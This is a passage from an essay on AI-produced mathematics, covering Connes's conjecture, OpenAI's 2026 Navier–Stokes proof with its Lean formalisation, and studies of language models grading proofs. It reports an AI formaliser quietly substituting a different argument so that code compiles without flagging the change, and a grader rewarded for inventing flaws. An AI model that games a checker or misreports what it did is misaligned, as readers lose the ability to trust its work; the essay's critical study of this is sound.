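Zhou's paper is better evidence that it doesn't. It gives a different counterexample, found mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and drafted by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou keeps the commutative part the same and changes how H acts on it. He checked selected parts in Lean, went through the argument himself and thanks several mathematicians, including Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom, for comments. He also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T). Both constructions came from models made by one company and use a similar idea, so they are not fully independent. Still, the conjecture as Connes stated it is very probably false.

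Here too, people have to say which question they want answered. Zhou explains that specialists had come to think Connes's original conjecture was too broad, and that Houdayer had formulated a narrower version for higher rank lattices, which are certain groups with a geometric origin. Neither counterexample settles the narrower version.

Even if a statement were correct, checking its proof would also not verify claims about credit. OpenAI had said that the main results on its ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the results used recent ideas without properly citing them. OpenAI later changed the wording of its announcement.

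### Can a program check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no formal check can establish fidelity. They take the argument from a 1988 paper about computer programs by the philosopher James Fetzer. A proof can show that a program meets a formal specification, but it can't show how the machine running the program will behave, because the machine is a physical object. In mathematics, the intended question corresponds to the machine, because it exists in papers, seminars, examples and habits of use, and no formal text fully defines it.

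A program cannot check on its own that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. It can only compare S with something formal, so someone has to write a formal version of Q, S′, and we then need to know whether S′ expresses Q. Checking S′ against another formal version, S″, raises the same question again, so at some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement means what it should.

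The argument is convincing, but it establishes less than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. It shows that a person has to make the last judgement, but not how hard that judgement is. Formal checks can replace a difficult judgement with several easy ones.

Test lemmas, like those in Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment, help check that a formal definition means what it should. A non-specialist knows that 3 is odd, and trying to prove it in Lean would expose a definition that makes every number even. Proving that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses rules out a vacuous theorem like `anything`. For property (T), one could prove that every finite group has it and that the integers, under addition, do not. A definition so weak that every group satisfied it would fail the test on the integers. Such tests can still miss an error in the question itself, as in the easier version of Problem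 124, where every definition would have passed.

Independent formalisations can expose a slip that one person would repeat. Two people formalise the same statement separately, and then someone proves in Lean that the versions agree. Once both statements have been proved, showing that they are equivalent is trivial, because any two proved theorems imply each other, even Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4. It is more useful to compare the definitions, for example by proving that every group has property (T) under one person's definition exactly when it does under the other's.

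Even then, both people may start from the same mistake. Two faithful formalisations of Erdős's 1997 wording would agree and both miss the harder question. Separate efforts can also share weak points, as two Lean versions of the unit-distance proof did. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one of 14,831 lines and compares it with an independent one of roughly 33,000. Both assumed the same two results from earlier number theory without proving them. The team behind the shorter version compared the statements of those results with the original papers by hand, and a matching certificate from the other team could not have replaced that check. In June, Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced a third version, written by ChatGPT under his direction, that assumed neither result.

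Translating a formal statement back into prose lets people who don't know Lean examine it. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 with a formal proof, which Sothanaphan (2026) rewrote as ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* so that more people could read it. For Problem 124, Bloom directed readers to a short prose version of the proof on his website's forum, from which they could judge how easy the question was.

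A translator can also hide the error. Someone who sees a definition named `PropertyT` will naturally write "Kazhdan's property (T)", and the reader will then see the standard term even if the code defines something else. The translation has to spell out each local definition instead of repeating its name. A language model that wrote the formal statement is a poor choice of translator, because its prose may give the intended meaning that it failed to express in Lean.

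Kallel and El Louadi expect AI to make certified proofs almost free, while the price of an expert reading stays the same and experts remain scarce. They recommend that journals name, credit and if possible pay someone to certify each formal statement. But that person can build on earlier checks. Once specialists have examined and tested a definition of property (T) in Mathlib, the next theorem about property (T) can use it, and that theorem's readers will have one fewer definition to check.

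## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026

Even when a formal statement has the right meaning, its Lean proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. This became a practical concern in autumn 2026, after OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that answered one of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

### A vortex that blows up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a continuous fluid, ignoring its individual molecules. A flow that starts out smooth might always stay smooth, or its speed might grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made deciding between these possibilities one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem. Statements A and B are that flows stay smooth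 when no outside force acts on them, while C and D are that some smooth force makes a flow break down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on 8 September. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays bounded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the proof does not address the unforced version, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

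Finding a force to go with a given flow is easy. One can choose any flow, see by how much the equations fail to balance, and call the difference the force. The hard part, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, is to choose a flow that blows up while this difference stays smooth. The paper uses a vortex whose core gets narrower as it spins faster. Let τ be the time left before the blowup, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), and the speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The energy of the core is roughly its volume times the square of the speed:

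τ^(3/2 − h) · τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

The core's energy approaches 0 as the remaining time τ does. With h = 0.005, for example, dividing τ by 10,000 makes the fluid about 105 times faster but divides the core's energy by about 87.

With the vortex alone, the force needed to balance the equations would still become infinite in a ring around the core, where it joins the slower fluid outside. The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses in this ring, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part.

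About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise it. The results were a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon after the release, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that no human was known to have read the paper in full. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) roughly estimated that formalising it by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or about 800 hours a page.

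The release also started a dispute over credit, because OpenAI had begun work after hearing rumours about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. They published proofs for simpler fluid equations twelve hours before the announcement. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

The Lean code came with instructions for checking it with Comparator, according to OpenAI's repository description, *NavierStokesAndEuler*. Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that people still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original question, the issue that arose with Connes's conjecture. But the main criticism of the Lean code concerned the proof rather than the formal statement.

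### How a false proof got a certificate

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean's acceptance of the code does not show that OpenAI's paper is correct. Their first example is a deliberately wrong proof of a theorem in school algebra, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and stated that neither factor is negative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

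Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for that argument in Lean. Astra returned code that compiled, because it had used the correct factorisation instead. A Lean proof along these lines could be:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
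```

The line beginning `have` contains the factorisation, and `ring` checks it by expanding the right-hand side. `ring` would fail on the factorisation in the wrong proof, so no literal translation of that proof could have compiled. A user who checked only whether the code compiled would conclude that the argument they had typed in was sound.

A correct proof can also change when it is translated into Lean. The second example is a proof that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0. The informal proof changes to coordinates that make A diagonal, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, and adds up the squares of the eigenvalues. Astra's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds up the squares of all the entries of A. If A has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the second gives 1 +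 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are valid, but the Lean code doesn't check the one about eigenvalues.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, this happens because developers judge such a translation by whether it compiles. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, but that test doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

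People formalising a proof can also repair it as they go, but they usually notice the error and tell others. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández found the mistake in Roby's 1965 paper because they were trying to follow his argument. An AI system formalising the same proof could have substituted the correct version of the theorem he misquoted without reporting it, and nobody would have learned that the published proof was wrong.

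### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe in OpenAI's proof is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat whenever either variable increases by 1. Given a smooth function F of this kind with average 0, the lemma solves the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for φ. It then bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of F. The paper needs derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs them up to order m + 5.

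These numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂), and integers farther from 0 mean faster oscillation. Solving the equation divides each wave by d = (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, apart from a constant factor. Because √2 is irrational, d is 0 only when k₁ and k₂ are both 0, and F has no such wave because its average is 0. But d can be close to 0, as for k = (12, −5), where it is about −0.029 and dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times larger.

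The divisor d can't shrink too quickly as |k|, the length of k, grows. Multiplying d by k₂ − (√2 + 1)k₁ gives k₂² − 2k₁k₂ − k₁², which is a nonzero whole number, so dividing by d multiplies a wave's size by at most about |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by at most about |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m + 4), so the waves in the mth derivatives of φ shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. The number of waves with |k| close to n is roughly proportional to n, so together they contribute at most about n · 1/n³ = 1/n², and the sum over all n is finite.

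With m + 5 derivatives, each wave shrinks like 1/|k|⁴ and the sum converges more easily. With m + 3, the contributions would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite total. The paper therefore uses as few derivatives as this method allows, and the Lean code uses one more than necessary.

This calculation supports the paper's stronger bound, so the mismatch doesn't reveal a mistake in Lemma 8.6. The extra derivative may well be harmless, since F is smooth, and the formal proof reached its conclusion with the weaker bound. But the kernel did not check the bound printed in the paper, or whether the paper's later steps would work with the weaker one.

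### Another route past the pressure

The second mismatch is larger. A proof of statement C must rule out every smooth flow with the given force and starting point, so finding one flow that blows up isn't enough. OpenAI's paper therefore takes two flows with the same force and starting point and shows that the difference between their velocities, w, must be 0. The argument works inside a ball of radius R and then lets R grow. For each R, it must bound what the difference in pressure contributes near the edge of the ball.

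The paper's bound is

(C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)],

and the one in the Lean code is

C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

Here B measures the size of w in the ball, A measures how fast w changes there, and C does not depend on R. Multiplying in the paper's factor of 1/R makes the last terms agree, but not the others. In particular, the paper's bound doesn't involve A. The paper's inequality relating A and B bounds B in terms of A, so it can't be used to remove A from the Lean bound.

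The two proofs also use different mathematics. Both need to control Riesz transforms, operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The paper uses a theorem from the literature about how these operations affect the L^(3/2) norm, which measures a function's size using its 3/2 power. The Lean proof divides the calculation up differently and needs only the corresponding fact for squares, which is easy to prove. This approach requires an extra derivative, which brings A into the bound. Astra may have chosen it to avoid formalising the harder theorem. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

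### What the certificate covers

If the kernel is sound and the formal statement is right, the Navier–Stokes theorem is true. But the argument the kernel checked differs from the paper's at these two places, so the theorem can be established while the written proof remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they want it peer reviewed like any other proof.

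The certificate means that nobody will find a counterexample to the paper's conclusion, and it covers any lemma that appears in the same form in the paper and the code. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that this kind of check may offer no confidence at all in the original argument. They describe two mismatches in detail but don't count how many lemmas agree, so the rest of the paper may follow the code closely or hardly at all.

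OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, one of the critics, also thinks that the Lean code contains a real solution and that the problem is unlikely to be fatal. If OpenAI is right, only one of its two proofs has a certificate. The code repository's description is literally accurate because it refers only to formalisations of the paper's "results", not its arguments, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

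Flyspeck had a milder version of this problem, since its team formalised Hales's blueprint, not the proof the referees had read. But the team said so, and the published book gives its lemmas the same codes as the formal proof. A similar index for an AI-written paper would help readers find where the paper and the formal proof differ.

### Asking a model to compare them

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra, from the same family as the model that had written the Lean code, whether the code faithfully translated Lemma 8.6. It found the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds and gave the relevant lines of code. It took 3 minutes and 8 seconds on the pressure bound. Checking these answers by hand was delicate and took much longer.

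This suggests that AI systems could cheaply look for mismatches before a company releases a paper. It is weaker evidence that they would find most mismatches, because the systems were told which lemma or bound to check and that its translation might be unfaithful. A fairer test would give a model many lemmas, only some of which had changed in translation, and count both false alarms and misses.

One attempt to use AI systems for this kind of check went badly. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon disputed this. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as formalised, and he could not find one without a fatal error. This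 is one person's verdict on one book, but such errors had got past the automated checks.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case.

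They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with integer coefficients from a list and defines N as the smallest non-negative integer n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in non-negative integers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r is defined only if N exists.

Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n there is a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no N. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, a convention like defining division by zero to be zero. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the equation holds. But the original text was meaningless, and a faithful translator should have refused to translate it.

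To refuse in exactly the right cases, a program would need to determine, for every polynomial, whether N exists. Testing a single n is already as hard as the halting problem, because it means ruling out infinitely many possible solutions. With a device that solves the halting problem, the program could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It would eventually find N if there were one, but otherwise it would run forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device would solve the problem. They also construct a series of similar definitions whose difficulty has no upper limit.

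The theorem applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every text, and it implies very little about any particular paper. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although no method works for all programs. A translator could require the author to prove that N exists before accepting its definition. It would reject some meaningful texts, but it would never give a meaning to a meaningless one. A human referee would reasonably ask for the same proof.

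The theorem also doesn't explain what happened at Lemma 8.6. The paper's bound there is unambiguous, and it was easy to compare with the code once someone asked.

### What did people learn?

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Buckmaster expected deeper insight into the equations to provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which an answer alone would not.

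Terence Tao had a better experience with the proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge for a simpler set of fluid equations. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao by phone in half an hour, which Tao called "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. That proof had also relied heavily on AI. In a public statement that Quanta quotes, Buckmaster wrote that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read, and he apologised for one of the three papers they were releasing, calling it "AI slop". Buckmaster could explain the main ideas in half an hour because he had already done the work of understanding the proof.

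On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In a passage quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which is similar to what Thurston wrote in 1994. They also warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could use up the problems that lead people to new ideas. It was too early for much evidence for or against that prediction. OpenAI later set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share its results, but NPR notes that the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new ones.

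Other mathematicians valued the answer for its own sake. Fefferman told Quanta that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved", though he considered the heroes to be Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the underlying strategy without AI. Computational Complexity called the result an incredible accomplishment. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Timothy Gowers, who had not read the paper, thought the result was symbolically "a big moment".

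An answer can be useful before anyone understands the proof. Nobody needs to spend years trying to prove that a smooth force can never cause blowup, and a referee who receives a claimed proof of this now has a global objection to it. A certificate also gives people a reason to study a difficult paper, because they know that its main claim is true. But the mismatches weaken that reason, since the argument in the paper may not be the one that Lean accepted.

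### The releases of October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, which it handled differently, according to Hindustan Times. One was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for 3-SAT must be. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so that experts could start working through it.

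The third concerned another Millennium Prize Problem, whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with the proof and wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. At the end of October, outsiders could not read it or run a checker on it. The committee may save other people from wasting time on a bad proof, but five readers are few for a proof of that length. Deolalikar's much shorter manuscript had hundreds of commenters within days.

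### A readable version

People have since begun rewriting the Navier–Stokes proof for human readers. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, released in September, Lei and Ren (2026) give what they call a readable and accessible account of how to construct the background flow, including the core of the vortex. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they add a simpler linear model that explains the core more clearly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), released in November, covers the pulses that cancel the infinite part of the force.

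The September 2026 paper *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* uses the coordinates of OpenAI's construction to re-examine an exact solution from 1998. It also notes that, as of 12 September, nobody had published a refereed, independent verification of OpenAI's proof.

Rewriting the proof is also a way of checking it, because the person rewriting it has to follow the paper's argument to explain why a step works. Astra could instead replace that argument with any other that Lean would accept.

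## Language models as graders of proofs

Few people have time to read the Navier–Stokes paper and a kernel can't process it, but a language model can read it in minutes. AI developers now use language models to grade informal proofs, most of which other models wrote.

Like a kernel, a language-model grader is automated and doesn't tire. Unlike a kernel, it reads ordinary prose, so nobody has to formalise the proof first. It can be wrong, as a person can. It doesn't follow fixed rules in reaching a verdict, and it may accept a proof on one run and reject it on the next. The wording of a proof can also influence it. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) instruct their grader to ignore any request for leniency in a proof.

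In principle, such a grader can also find problems with a proof as a whole. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics might detect that a claimed theorem contradicts a known one, which a kernel cannot do.

A language model had already screened Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, yet experts found fundamental flaws in more than two thirds of the answers they graded.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, the model reads a problem and a proof and returns a single verdict, which is either a mark, usually from 0 to 7 as in mathematical olympiads, or just "correct" or "incorrect". It often also receives a reference solution and a marking scheme that gives points for each part of the argument. A good proof may not follow the reference solution, so *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) sorts the known solutions into approaches and marks each proof against a scheme for the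 approach it takes. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) lists faults that should lead to rejection, including a fundamentally flawed strategy and proving something other than what the problem requires.

A second design has the model find where the proof goes wrong. Another prompt in the same paper tells the model to read from the beginning and stop at the first bad step. But the first error may not be the one that matters. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to prove that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. The model showed that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, but it never showed that a shortest curve exists. The expert who marked the proof called this omission a fatal error, and also noted a harmless mix-up over a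 sign four steps earlier.

The missing step is essential, because without it the same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. If n is greater than 1, then n² is greater than n, so n is not the largest, which leaves only 1. A grader that stopped at the sign error would reject the proof without noticing this more serious flaw.

A third design runs the grader several times. In pessimistic verification, a proof passes only if no run finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a version that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. These three rounds take at most seven checks. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that requiring every run to accept makes an acceptance more trustworthy, while a majority vote accepts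 more of the correct proofs. Kong and colleagues required eight acceptances from a grader they had trained. In a test on only 94 proofs, this lowered the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15% and raised the share of valid proofs rejected from 19% to 21%.

The fourth design adds a second model to check the first one's criticisms. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the grader's. A grader that gave 0 to a fatally flawed proof therefore received the full reward even if the flaw it described did not exist.

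Shao and colleagues then had experts score the grader's criticisms, and trained a second model to judge whether each reported problem was real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score, so the grader no longer gained by inventing flaws. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the grader predicted experts' scores no more accurately than before. The second model was used both to set the reward and to measure quality, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

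### How far experts agree

Researchers test graders against expert verdicts, but experts don't always agree with each other. Fang and colleagues had two mathematicians independently label 180 AI-written proofs, and the two agreed on whether a proof was acceptable in 89.4% of cases. When both rejected a proof, they chose the same step as the first serious error 52.8% of the time, and came within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. A grader that names a different step from the expert may therefore have found a real problem.

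Graders disagree more when the marking scale is finer. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that two experts gave the same mark out of 7 to 58% of solutions and differed by at most one point on 85%. The solutions came from a set of 48 based on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

*IMProofBench* (2025) compared 144 pairs of human judgements on 43 research-level questions. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Specialists may do better than the second figure suggests, because the people who normally grade each question know its subject better than the extra graders did.

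Graders can settle some of these differences through discussion. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently marked more than 40% of the solutions and then discussed their disagreements. This fits the experiments on textbook proofs, in which mathematicians all rejected clear mistakes but disagreed about how much an author could leave out.

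### How often graders are wrong

A grader can accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one, and an overall agreement score doesn't show which error it makes more often. Three studies from 2026 report enough data to measure the two errors separately.

Fang and colleagues tested a grader that combined eight reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, any one of which could reject a proof. The 600 proofs were answers to university textbook problems, and the grader had a reference solution. One expert labelled all of them without seeing the grader's verdicts, a second labelled the 180 mentioned above, and a third settled disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent all the proofs, Fang and colleagues found that 8.7% of accepted proofs were wrong and 18.1% of rejected proofs were correct.

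Those percentages are shares of the grader's verdicts, so they depend on how many of the proofs were correct. Out of 1,000 such proofs, the grader would accept about 423, of which 37 would be wrong, and reject 577, of which 104 would be correct. It therefore accepted about 7% of the wrong proofs (37 of 510) and rejected about 21% of the correct ones (104 of 490).

Kong and colleagues used 888 AI-written proofs at university level, which people with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked from beginning to end. The graders had no reference solution. The third study, *SnapJudge* (2026), is much smaller. It used 30 proofs from machine learning papers, 17 in which conference reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was told in its prompt that every published proof has some defect, so it had to judge how serious the defect was. In the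 table, a severity score of at least 5 out of 10 counts as a rejection.

| Grader | Study | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, eight reviews | Fang and colleagues | about 7% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *SnapJudge* | 5 of 17 (29%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Kong and colleagues | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kong and colleagues | 29.4% | 21.9% |
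| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kong and colleagues | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kong and colleagues | 62.1% | 3.6% |

The top row looks best partly because that grader had an easier task. It had a reference solution and eight attempts, and the proofs came from versions of a fairly small model. Kong and colleagues chose to keep proofs on which another automatic grader had given inconsistent verdicts. They also counted a proof as invalid even if its only error was small and repairable, so a referee would probably accept some of the invalid proofs that Claude accepted.

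Comparisons between models are fairer within one study. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing undergraduate-level proofs but accepted more than twice as many invalid proofs as GPT-5.5, so being good at writing proofs evidently doesn't make a model a strict grader.

A model can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but it scored 55.1 out of 100 on those proofs when Kong and colleagues also gave marks for identifying the right error.

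Marking schemes help language models grade proofs, but not enough to match experts. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in olympiad solutions and measured agreement between marks with a weighted kappa. This score is 1 for identical marks and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. The experts scored 0.76. The models first compared scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them.

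*K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes authors make. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead uses real errors that expert referees found in each proof. GPT-5.5 then decides whether a grader has found the same defect. This scoring treats the referees' list as complete, so a grader would get no credit for a genuine error that the referees missed.

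People still grade the proofs in some research-level tests. First Proof, for example, gives AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), its second round produced 39 submissions, and each received at least two reports from expert referees.

### What changed since 2025

Early graders were often far too generous. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reviews the human studies of olympiad proofs from 2025, including *Proof or Bluff?* by Petrov and colleagues, and concludes that models frequently overrated proofs that merely looked plausible.

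They found the same problem at university level in their own experiment. Five models wrote solutions to 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them, with two experts per problem where possible. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that they failed (22.5 of the 32.3 in every hundred).

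Automatic grading can look more accurate when marks are averaged. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-GradingBench, reports that an automatic grader's average marks for different models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. Averages can match even when individual marks don't, because an undeserved pass and an undeserved fail cancel out. The paper still recommends human experts for important grades.

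*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs that people marked correct or incorrect, and GPT-5 was the best model at predicting those verdicts. *Hard2Verify* (2025) covers individual steps in olympiad answers by leading models, and counts a step as wrong if the step depends on an earlier mistake. A proof assistant's kernel would accept such a step if it followed from the earlier statement, and would reject only the faulty proof of that statement.

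These tests differ too much to show a trend by themselves, but Kong and colleagues gave the same proofs to two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, accepted 35.0% of invalid proofs and rejected 33.1% of valid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of invalid proofs and rejected 21.1% of valid ones.

### Which errors do graders miss?

Kong and colleagues also classified the error in each invalid proof accepted by two of their graders, GPT-5.5 and a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview.

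| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5 (112 proofs) | Intern-S2-Preview (251 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Step asserted without adequate reason | 51 | 100 |
| Miscalculation | 15 | 32 |
| Missing case or unfinished argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Attempt to prove the opposite of the truth | 0 | 1 |
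| Other | 2 | 6 |

Unjustified steps are the largest group for both graders. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 solutions on which its automatic checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed. Inspection showed that the checker had wrongly accepted ten that left out an important step and had been too strict with two.

But Kong and colleagues do not give the total number of errors of each kind, so the table does not show which kinds are hardest to catch. Suppose 500 proofs contained an unjustified step and only 20 contained a missing case. Overlooking 51 of the first kind and 14 of the second would mean catching about 90% of the unjustified steps but only 30% of the missing cases.

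They suggest that graders have trouble detecting faults that require looking at the argument as a whole. The evidence for this is weak, since most of the errors GPT-5.5 missed were unjustified steps, miscalculations or false statements, which a reader could find by examining one part of the proof closely. The classification also has no category for a strategy that could never work. The closest is an attempt to prove the opposite of the truth, which was rarely among the errors either grader missed. This could mean that graders detect such attempts easily, or that few were left after Kong and colleagues removed the proofs that were easy to judge.

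These experiments do not show whether a language-model grader has the "sense of smell" Tao describes. A test of that would need to mix proofs that have plausible individual steps but a hopeless strategy with correct proofs of similar difficulty.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like a routine omission or an equivalent choice of notation. *K2-Horizon* notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, partly because either can involve only a couple of symbols. A kernel also rejects a proof with harmless omissions, but it is certain to accept the proof once someone fills them in.

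### Why half the accepted proofs can be wrong

The number of wrong proofs a grader accepts depends on how many it is given. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. The grader then accepts 90 of the 100 correct proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

If 900 of the proofs had been correct, the same grader would have accepted 810 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones, so only about 1% of the accepted proofs would have been wrong. A grader that works well on textbook exercises can therefore give poor results on open problems, even if its error rates stay the same.

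Now suppose a second grader with the same error rates also reads the first 1,000 proofs, and a proof passes only if both graders accept it. If their errors are independent, 81 correct proofs (90% of 90) and 9 wrong ones (10% of 90) pass. The second grader rejects 81 wrong proofs that the first accepted, but also 9 correct ones.

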